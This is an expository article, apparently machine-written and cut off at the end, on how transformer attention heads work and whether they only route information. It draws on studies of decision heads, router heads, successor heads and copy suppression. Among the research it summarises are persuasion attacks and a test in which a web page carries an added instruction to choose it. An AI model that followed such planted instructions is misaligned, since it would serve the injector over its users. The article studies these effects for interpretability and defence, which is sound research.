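# Comparing attention patterns in base and fine-tuned language models, and the view of attention heads as information routers

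## What an attention head computes

An attention pattern is a grid of numbers that a language model produces while processing text. Each row belongs to one token (a word or piece of a word), and its numbers show how strongly that token draws on itself and on each earlier token. A large model produces a thousand or more of these grids for a single text, one per attention head. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a chat assistant or a specialist, can alter the grids, so researchers compare them before and after to learn what changed. Much of this work treats a head as a router, which selects information at one place in the text and passes it to another, but researchers dispute whether heads only copy information. Both the comparisons and the dispute depend on what a head calculates.

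### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models split text into word-pieces called tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes their basic training task as predicting the most probable next token from the text so far. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then revises these vectors. Most language models are based on the transformer. In a standard transformer, each layer has a set of attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time.

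Heads and MLPs do not overwrite a token's vector. Each reads it, computes a result of the same length and adds that result back in. The running vector at a position is the *residual stream*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its passage through layer $\ell$ as two additions, which come to this for position $i$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} h(x^{\ell-1})_i, \qquad x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

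The sum runs over the heads of the layer, and $h(x^{\ell-1})_i$ is what head $h$ contributes at position $i$. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

Much of the vocabulary of this field comes from a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, being simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since. Components can write along different directions of this long vector and so keep out of each other's way, and what one of them writes stays there until a later one subtracts it. (They saw hints that some heads and some MLP neurons do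 exactly that kind of clearing.)

MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and each contains a non-linear function that lets it compute things a weighted sum cannot. But an MLP processes each token position separately. Only attention heads can move information between positions, which is why they attract so much interest.

### One head, step by step

For a head in layer $\ell$, let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ after the previous layer. The head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are learned during training and then stay the same for every text.

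The head first computes a *query* for the current position, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a *key* for every position, $k_j = W_K x_j$. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$, is the score $s_{ij}$, which is high when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point the same way. Next comes the *causal mask*. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, write it as a matrix that adds minus infinity to the score of every position after $i$ and zero to the rest, so that no token can draw on text that follows it. The *softmax* function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total of its row:

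$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. Its entries are never negative and each row sums to 1.

So far the head has settled only where to look. To produce something it computes a *value* for each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, averages the values with the weights in row $i$, and multiplies the average by $W_O$, which stretches it back to the full length of the residual stream. All of these operations are linear, so they collapse into one expression:

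$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Researchers commonly omit layer normalization and position from these formulas, as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) does explicitly. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. Llama 3, for example, accounts for position by rotating its queries and keys, so the score also depends on the distance between $i$ and $j$.

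### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues rewrite the same computation in terms of two matrix products. Before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, a score is $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$, so the query and key weights matter only through their product. They call this product the *QK circuit*, and it determines where the head attends. The value and output weights likewise matter only through the product $W_O W_V$, the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head writes from any token it attends to. Both products are large square matrices of low rank. Everything a head moves passes through a value vector of 64 or 128 numbers, so the head can read only a low-dimensional part of the residual stream at the source token.

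An attention head's choice of source tokens is completely separable from what it reads from them and how it writes that information. Suppose we run a model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has no MLPs and we ignore layer normalization, its output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because a head is non-linear only in how it computes its attention pattern.

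The separation also limits what one head can do. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever word is attending. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in their small models.

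An attention head's QK and OV circuits are separable, but both read from the same residual stream. If training changes what an earlier layer writes there, a later head's attention pattern and values can both change even though its own weights have not.

### Three tokens, worked through

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the text is "Mary likes tea" and the residual stream has two entries per token: $x_1 = (2, 0)$ for "Mary", $x_2 = (0, 1)$ for "likes" and $x_3 = (1, 0)$ for "tea". Queries, keys and values have length one, so $\sqrt{d_h} = 1$. The query weights are $W_Q = (1\;\;1)$, the key and value weights are both $(1\;\;0)$, and $W_O$ puts its input into the second entry of the stream.

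The queries are then 2, 1 and 1, and the keys are 2, 0 and 1. For "tea" the scores are $1 \times 2 = 2$, $1 \times 0 = 0$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which total 11.11, and division gives the bottom row of the pattern:

| Current token | weight on "Mary" | weight on "likes" | weight on "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "likes" | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |
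| "tea" | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The first row would read 1, 0, 0 with any weights at all, since the first token has nothing but itself to attend to.

The values are 2, 0 and 1, the same as the keys. For "tea" the weighted average is $0.665 \times 2 + 0.090 \times 0 + 0.245 \times 1 = 1.575$. The head adds $(0, 1.575)$ to the residual stream at "tea", changing it from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1.575)$. The same steps change the residual stream to $(0, 2.762)$ at "likes" and $(2, 2)$ at "Mary".

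Flipping the sign of $W_O$ leaves every entry of the pattern unchanged, but the head now writes $(0, -1.575)$ at "tea", the exact opposite of its original output. Doubling $W_Q$ instead leaves the OV circuit unchanged and sharpens the pattern, so that "tea" puts 0.867 of its weight on "Mary". A pattern by itself is therefore weak evidence about a mechanism. The web note *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* states that a head can "attend to the right token and write irrelevant information".

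### What "between layers" means

A head in layer $\ell$ reads the residual streams at its own and earlier positions as layer $\ell - 1$ left them, and writes to its own position, where later components can read the result. The common description of heads as moving information between layers is therefore loose. All heads in a layer receive the same input, so none reads another's output. In the example, a second head in the same layer would still read $(2, 0)$ at "Mary", while a head in the next layer would read $(2, 2)$ plus whatever the MLP had added.

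An attention head thus moves information from position $j$ to position $i$. The residual connection carries $x_i$ to the next layer at the same position by adding it to the head's output. The $(2, 0)$ at "Mary" would therefore reach the next layer even if the head's output were zero. When a position attends to itself, as "tea" does with weight 0.245, that part of the head's output is a transformed copy of information already at that position.

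Attention heads can use the output of heads in earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, according to whether the earlier head's output feeds the queries, keys or values of the later one. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves. Their best-known example is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. To make this possible, a head in a lower layer writes information about the preceding token at each position, and the induction head's keys use that information. The induction head's attention pattern does not show this dependence on the lower head.

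### Base models, fine-tuning and the tools of comparison

A *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), it is the raw pretrained model, trained only to continue text, but in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), it has already been instruction-tuned and answers as an assistant. A small difference between "base" and "fine-tuned" means less in the second case, because much of the change from raw text prediction has already happened in both models.

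*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on new data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes open models made by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 base models in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate answers paired with prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Tülu 3 gives the reward only when a check confirms that the answer is correct. The team released the *checkpoint*, the saved set of weights, from each stage, so outsiders can compare consecutive stages as well as the base and final models.

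Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. Loos and Eberle use rank 32, which for a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They apply LoRA to all linear modules, so their fine-tuning can alter the QK and OV circuits as well as the MLPs.

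The *KV cache* stores the keys and values of tokens the model has already processed. Because of the causal mask, later text cannot change them, so the model computes them once and reuses them when it computes attention for each new token. Some recent models do not keep this cache in every layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the three models that Loos and Eberle test, 24 of the 32 attention layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing list. These layers have no softmax pattern to compare.

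An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of a head's attention regardless of its meaning. Gu and colleagues found that in the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. The first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, so this attention adds little to the output. Gu and colleagues attribute sinks at least partly to the softmax, which makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head must assign its full weight even when no token is useful. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks this constraint, no sinks appeared. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes newer designs in which a gate lets a head write nothing. Sinks can make two attention patterns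 look more alike than they otherwise would.

The last tool is *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some internal values during a run with values saved from another run and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the internal state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that state was enough to cause the change in this context.

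The saved activations can also come from a different model run on the same prompt. The experiment then tests different things depending on which term of the formula the experimenter replaces. Patching a head's output replaces the whole sum $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. Patching the KV cache replaces the keys and values of past tokens, while the receiving model still computes its own queries. Swapping the attention pattern replaces only $A_{ij}$, so the head's output still depends on the receiving model's $W_O W_V x_j$.

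## The claim that attention heads route information

Swapping attention patterns between runs is informative only if selecting a source and passing on its content are separate operations. Describing heads as routers assumes that they are. Beckmann and Queloz describe heads this way, and *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses the heading "Decision heads route, rather than reason". This description can mean at least three things, which require very different amounts of evidence.

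The weakest version of the claim is that only attention moves information between positions. This follows from the architecture of a standard transformer, in which every other component works on one position at a time. It is true however a head changes the information it moves.

A stronger claim is that where a head attends is separable from what it passes on. This is also true algebraically, because the weight $A_{ij}$ and the content $W_O W_V x_j$ are separate factors. But only experiments on a trained model can show how much its behaviour depends on each factor. If a head's values were nearly the same at every position, for example, moving its attention would barely change its output.

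The strongest version of the claim is that heads only copy information and that the computation happens elsewhere. The architecture doesn't require this. An OV circuit can apply any low-rank linear map, and some heads do change the information they move, so researchers have to establish copying separately for each head. The claim also ignores the QK circuit, which does part of the computation that determines which earlier token is relevant.

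### Matching and copying

The induction head is the standard example of a head that copies. Suppose the text is "Nora Finch rang. Later Nora", with one token per word, and the model has to predict the next token.

1. At "Finch", a head in a lower layer attends to the preceding token and writes "the token before this one is Nora" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Nora", the induction head computes a query that matches keys containing "comes after Nora". The score for "Finch" is high, and the softmax gives it most of the weight.
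3. The value at "Finch" contains the identity of that token. The OV circuit writes it at the second "Nora" in a form that raises the probability of "Finch" as the next token.

The QK circuit does the matching and the OV circuit does the copying. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found the same division in heads that match much less exactly. They studied Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 with HeadVis, the company's tool for inspecting attention heads. The tool can break an attention score into contributions from pairs of *features*, which are directions in the residual stream with a recognisable meaning. In literal induction, the largest contribution comes from the pair "current token is X" at the query and "token after X" at the key.

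Induction heads in early layers of the model often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to be fuzzier. One middle-layer head matches rhymes. When a line of a poem ends in "gleam", which has not occurred before, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the top key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The top features in the OV circuit are "current token is a line break" on the reading side and "say a line break" on the writing side, as in literal induction, so the fuzziness is all in the QK circuit. Other heads match antonyms, words across languages, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

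These heads copy, but they also do some of the computing. Earlier layers supply the sound features, and the heads compare them.

Another head in the same model shows how much a QK circuit can contribute. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights have acted, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for others. The weights have turned "these belong together" into "do not attend". That is a computation, and its result appears only as a choice of source. (It is also only part of what this head does, since many of its examples in ordinary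 text do not fit the rule.)

### A head that copies the option it attends to

The most detailed case for copying comes from multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues gave four-option factual questions to instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. The clean version of each prompt has a neutral sentence before the options, while the persuasive version has a passage that argues for one wrong option by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. In one example, the right answer is Ferdinand Magellan and the passage praises Christopher Columbus as a navigator. The persuasive passages switched 42.5% of Llama-3's correct answers to the wrong option they argued for.

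To find the components responsible, Sun and colleagues ran each model on the persuasive prompt and overwrote the output of one head or MLP with its output from the clean run. The *restoration score* of a component $c$ is the average gain in the probability of the correct option:

$$R(c) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\,p_{\text{correct}}\big(x_i^{\text{pers}};\ a_c \leftarrow a_c(x_i^{\text{clean}})\big) - p_{\text{correct}}\big(x_i^{\text{pers}}\big)\right]$$

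Here $x_i^{\text{pers}}$ and $x_i^{\text{clean}}$ are the two versions of prompt $i$, and $a_c$ is what the component adds to the residual stream. Most components scored near zero. In Llama-3, head 24 of layer 17 (L17H24, counting from zero) scored 47.3 percentage points, and the next-highest head scored 12.0. Sun and colleagues call such heads *decision heads*. They found one each in Llama-3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, and two in Qwen3.

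These scores cover only clear-cut cases of persuasion. The team kept questions that all four models answered correctly on the clean prompt, and cases where the model then switched to the intended wrong option. The chosen option also had to lead the others by at least 0.10 in probability, both before and after the switch. For Llama-3, this left 277 of 1,179 prompt pairs.

The outputs of L17H24 fall into four clusters, one per option, roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions account for 84.5% of their variance. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from one corner to another. Patching only those three dimensions restored 50.4 points of probability, while patching all the others lowered it by 0.4 points.

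A head could produce these clusters by working out the answer or by copying it from whichever option it attends to. To decide between the two, Sun and colleagues passed the average representation of each option's tokens through the OV circuit and compared the result with the head's actual outputs. For matching options the cosine similarity was above 0.99, and for different options it was much lower. (The strength of the match varies between the five decision heads, though the matching option always comes out highest.)

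I would not put much weight on the 0.99 by itself.

A head's output is a weighted sum of what the OV circuit produces, so a head that attends mostly to one option will score highly whether or not it copies. The better evidence is that the option tokens form four separate clusters before the OV circuit acts, along the directions that the circuit reads. The tokens therefore already encode each option's identity, and the head carries it to the final token.

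A head that looks like a simple router on a multiple-choice task can have other functions that don't show up on that task, and copying one of four options may be a small part of what it does. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had identified as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In every case they examined, its OV circuit copied content from the attended token, while its QK circuit matched "content marked as relevant" with "about to produce such content". Another head had three unrelated functions, linking the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks.

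### Moving attention and leaving the values alone

If decision heads copy, changing where they attend should be enough to change the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this by patching only the attention pattern from the clean run into the persuasive run, while keeping the persuasive run's own values. The table shows the percentage-point gain in the probability of the correct option.

| Decision head | Whole output patched | Attention pattern only | Share recovered |
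|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, L17H24 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 89% |
| Gemma-3 12B, L29H11 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 87% |
| OLMo-2 7B, L18H19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H29 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H31 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 78% |

The attention pattern therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the effect in all four model families. The values probably account for some of the rest. The patch also covered only the list of answer options, so it left changes in attention to other parts of the prompt in place.

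In a second task, the models had to choose the best of four web pages as a source, and one page contained an added instruction to choose it. The attention pattern alone recovered nearly the whole effect in Llama-3 (31.9 of 32.2 points) and a somewhat smaller share in Gemma-3 (22.9 of 27.6).

In these experiments, both patches push the model towards the same answer, so the comparison depends on the size of the effects. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) designed a test in which the two patches should lead to different answers. They studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Their small models read a list of arrows between nodes and follow them from a given starting node.

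Suppose run 1 has reached C, and its list contains C→D. Run 2 has reached A, and its list contains A→B and C→E. Without intervention, run 1 answers D and run 2 answers B. Write $\alpha$ for a head's attention pattern and $V$ for its values. The two patches into run 2 are:

$$z_{\text{pattern}} = \alpha_1 V_2, \qquad z_{\text{output}} = \alpha_1 V_1$$

Patching the pattern should make the head read run 2's entry for C, which gives E. Patching the whole output should copy over D. The pattern patch produced E in 77.8% of cases, and the output patch produced D in 80.9%. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that they had lightly fine-tuned to track who holds a letter after several transfers, and got 71.1% and 93.8% respectively. Neither run produces E without patching, so this is strong evidence that these models use the choice of source and the content separately.

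Attention patterns can also determine how far a model advances in one loop. Wu and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained two linear maps that alter the residual stream before an extra loop. One map makes the model advance by one arrow, and the other by two. When they moved the second layer's attention patterns from the two-arrow run into the one-arrow run, two-arrow answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised one-arrow answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. They chose the three models for this test because the models' intermediate answers advanced at both speeds, so other models may behave differently.

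This result does not show that attention heads only route information. Before a head can attend to the entry two arrows ahead, the model has to work out which entry that is. The attention pattern contains the answer, so patching the pattern transfers the answer along with the routing.

An experimenter can avoid importing such results by setting the attention weights by hand. Zou, Sun and colleagues did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), using a task where a model reports on changes to its own activations. The prompt lists ten labelled words. In some runs, the team added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one of the words, leaving the text unchanged. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B named the right position in 44% to 66% of altered runs,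 compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

One or two heads in each model, which Zou and colleagues call *router heads*, had the largest effect on this accuracy. The team altered one position, then forced the router heads at the final token to attend only to the word slot of a different position, which is the token just after that word. They did not modify the values.

| Answer after redirection | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
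|---|---|---|---|
| Position the heads now attend to | 63% | 70% | 36% |
| Position the team altered | 2% | 4% | 28% |
| Another position | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| "None" | 33% | 18% | 31% |

These results are averages over six ways of labelling the words. Gemma still chose the altered position in two of the six. In the other cases, the answer was mostly the position that attention had been redirected to, even though that position was unaltered. The router heads therefore seem to pass on the label of whichever position they attend to, rather than evidence that something has changed there.

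The router heads are nearly the same as the decision heads from the persuasion experiments: L17H24 in Llama, L24H29 and L24H31 in Qwen, and L29H11 in Gemma, where Zou and colleagues add L29H1. The two papers share three authors, so this overlap is not independent confirmation, but it does suggest that these heads select from lists in general and are not specific to persuasion.

The same task also depends on heads that fit the router description less well. Zou and colleagues identified groups of 32 *gate heads* in earlier layers, which influence whether the model reports any position at all. In Qwen, restoring the outputs of these heads to their values from an unaltered run raised "none" answers from 37.7% to 81.5%. The team split the change in each gate head's output into two parts:

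$$h' - h = \sum_j A'_j\, W_O\,(v'_j - v_j) \;+\; \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\, W_O\, v_j$$

Here $h$ is the head's output at the final token, $A_j$ is the attention weight from the final token to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value at token $j$. A prime marks the altered run. The first part comes from changed values and the second from changed attention. In every model, removing the first part reduced accuracy more than removing the second. A comparison of attention patterns would therefore detect the important change in the router heads but miss the more important part of the change in the gate heads.

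### Where the choice comes from

Persuasion does not alter a decision head's weights, so it must act through what the head reads. Sun and colleagues found that a single direction at the option tokens explains much of the change in attention. They approximated the head's attention score for token $j$ as a product of three numbers:

$$s_j \approx (u_q^{\top} r_q)\,(u_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k^{\top} r_j)$$

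Here $r_q$ and $r_j$ are the residual streams at the final token and at token $j$, and $W_{QK}$ is the QK circuit. The unit vectors $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fitted to reproduce the head's real scores. The first two factors are the same for every option, so only the last one, the *option-routing feature*, determines which option gets the most attention.

To test the feature, Sun and colleagues removed it from all of the head's keys, then added eight standard deviations of it to the key at the end of one option. If this had no effect, the model would choose that option 25% of the time. The rates were 56% in Llama-3, 76% in Gemma-3, 88% in OLMo-2 and 90% in Qwen3. Changing the values instead of the keys left the rate at 25% and switched no answers. The feature has a causal effect, but in Llama-3 even this large change to the keys failed in 44% of cases, so one direction is not the full explanation.

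The team also trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys, which can change where the heads attend but not what they copy. The correction raised Llama-3's accuracy under persuasion from 53.7% to 75.1% and preserved 95% of its decisions on clean prompts. On the web-page task, similar corrections preserved only 68% to 82% of the models' ordinary choices.

Earlier heads help to write the option-routing feature. Sun and colleagues found them by replacing the name in the persuasive passage with a generic phrase such as "a person" and patching activations between the two versions. Patching eight upstream heads together moved Llama-3's answers 72% of the way towards those of the original persuasive prompt. In Gemma-3 the figure was only 12%, though patching in the opposite direction closed 63% of the gap. Much of the effect disappeared when the team held the decision heads' attention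 patterns fixed during these patches, so the upstream heads act largely by changing where the decision heads attend.

This is K-composition, in which one head's output feeds the keys of a later head. *Talking Heads* (Merullo et al., 2024) develops the idea by describing *low-rank communication channels* between layers. An earlier head writes to a small subspace of the residual stream, and a later head reads from the same subspace. Two heads several layers apart can share a signal this way while the rest of the residual stream contains other information.

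Sun and colleagues measure how well an upstream head's output lines up with the direction that a decision head reads:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert u_k^{\top} B \rVert_2}{\lVert B \rVert_F}, \qquad B = T\, W_O W_V$$

$W_O W_V$ is the upstream head's OV circuit, and $T$ is an average linear estimate of how the layers in between transform its output. The score lies between 0 and 1, and its square is the share of the transformed map's squared size that lies along $u_k$. Scores were generally highest several layers before the decision head and lower in the layers just before it. The patching experiments found the strongest effects in broadly the same layers. These experiments are needed to show that two heads do communicate, because the score alone shows only that they could.

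Composition also makes attention patterns harder to read. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found that the head linking countries with foreign cities attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The weight fell to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at "a", which the later head's keys read. The later head's attention pattern shows a strong link between "Ivory" and "a", but not that the link depends on Zambia.

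## Heads that transform what they carry

The decision heads in the persuasion experiments write out whichever option they attend to. Testing whether all heads work this way requires a definition of copying that a head could fail to meet. A head copies if its OV circuit preserves the identity of the item it reads. It transforms if it writes a different item or lowers the probability of the item it read. The vector may change even when a head copies, as when it reads "current token is a line break" and writes "say a line break".

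The weights alone provide a first test. Suppose a head attends to one token, and the residual stream there contains information about that token only. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, calculate what the head would then add to the score of every possible next token. They call the resulting matrix the *effective OV circuit*:

$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the MLP of the first layer, and $W_U$ converts the residual stream into scores. Each column of $M$ corresponds to an attended token, and each row to a possible next token. If a head copies, the largest entry in each column is on the diagonal. The test measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it reveals little about heads that mainly feed later heads.

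### Successor heads

Some heads read a token such as "Monday" and write the next one in the sequence, "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues looked for these heads using eight kinds of ordered tokens, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes the test on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day in the "Monday" column of $M$. They call it a *successor head* if it passes on more than half of all the tokens. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

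An OV circuit is linear, so it is not obvious how it could add one to a number. Gould and colleagues studied head 0 of layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into a few recognisable features. They found ten features that correspond to last digits. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve". Because the model represents its input this way, the OV circuit needs only a short table of associations that turns the feature for each digit into higher scores for numbers that end in the next one.

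If this account is right, exchanging one digit feature for another should change what the head writes. Replacing the 5 in "fifth" with a 7 made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, these edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head favours larger numbers in general. They failed for days and letters, so the ten features are only part of the mechanism.

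Incrementing is only part of what this head does. In a sample of ordinary text, successions accounted for 38% of the head's total reduction in prediction error. The head also completed acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" before "OSD". Sometimes it just copied a token, so the same OV circuit can copy one input and transform another.

Later evidence is more limited. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models, each with about a billion active parameters, on sequences of days, months and numbers. Xu removed the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the current item, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads in the same layers.

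| Model | Five candidate heads removed | Five random heads removed (mean ± s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 points | −21 ± 30 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 points | −58 ± 18 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 points | −21 ± 32 |

Only the OLMo and Pythia results suggest successor heads, and neither is far above its control. But Xu chose the heads by their attention patterns, while Gould and colleagues define successor heads by their outputs. Pythia's top candidate put 91% of its attention on the preceding token. The experiment is better evidence against inferring a head's function from its attention pattern than against successor heads.

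### Copy suppression

A head can also lower the probability of a word it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a head in GPT-2 Small, head 7 of layer 10. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the score for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Both circuits fit this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry of $M$ is among the ten most negative in its column, so attending to a token suppresses that token. To test the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues compared a query representing the prediction of one token with keys for the whole vocabulary. The best match was the predicted token itself in 95.7% of cases, so the head attends to tokens the model is about to repeat.

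These are idealised inputs, so the team also measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text the description explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the attended token, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with averages. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the resulting change in the model's predictions (the KL divergence from the originals) and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the change when the head's whole direct effect is averaged out, then

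$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Restricting only the source tokens would have preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output would have preserved 81.1%. So the simple account of where the head attends is more complete than the account of what it writes.

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker cases in Pythia, but did not work out the mechanism there in the same detail.

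The suppression would not be visible from the attention pattern alone, and it also complicates experiments that remove heads. In sentences that introduce John and Mary and end with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", three heads in GPT-2 Small copy "John" to the output. When the team removed them, two suppressing heads lowered "John" less because they had less to suppress. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Removing a copying head can therefore understate its importance.

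### Attributes and tasks

Factual recall is a less clear-cut case. After "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to predict "Apple", which does not appear in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and in GPT-J:

1. Early MLPs add information about Beats Music to the residual stream at the last token of its name.
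2. Information about the relation "is owned by" reaches the final token.
3. In later layers, attention heads read the enriched subject and write the attribute at the final token.

They traced how information reaches the final token by setting selected attention scores to minus infinity over several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention from the final token to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation reached the final token in earlier layers than information about the subject. These results show where information travels, but not whether heads change it on the way.

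Geva and colleagues found this kind of extraction by attention in about 70% of predictions, and the heads' weights often encoded links between subjects and attributes. By the criterion above, a head that reads a company's name and writes its owner transforms what it carries. However, the early MLPs have already added much of the information about the subject. At the last subject token in later layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens in the residual stream are related to the subject, compared with only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's initial token vectors. If "Apple" is already among the stored attributes, the head selects it, which is closer to filtering than to working out a new fact.

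Even when the OV circuit only filters what a head carries, it affects the answer, so knowing that a head attends to a subject does not settle which fact about the subject it will write. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes *subject heads*, which extract the same attributes of a subject whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still raise the score of "basketball". Other heads attend mostly to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the same kind about as much as the score of the correct one.

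Some heads write information about a whole task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They recorded each head's average output at the final token, then inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers to see which heads restored the correct response. The *function vector* for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads $\mathcal{A}$:

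$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{h}^{\,t}$$

For GPT-J, ten heads were enough. Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with a query but no examples. The accuracies below are averages over six tasks, for queries that the model can answer given ten examples.

| Model | Query alone | Query and function vector |
|---|---|---|
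| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
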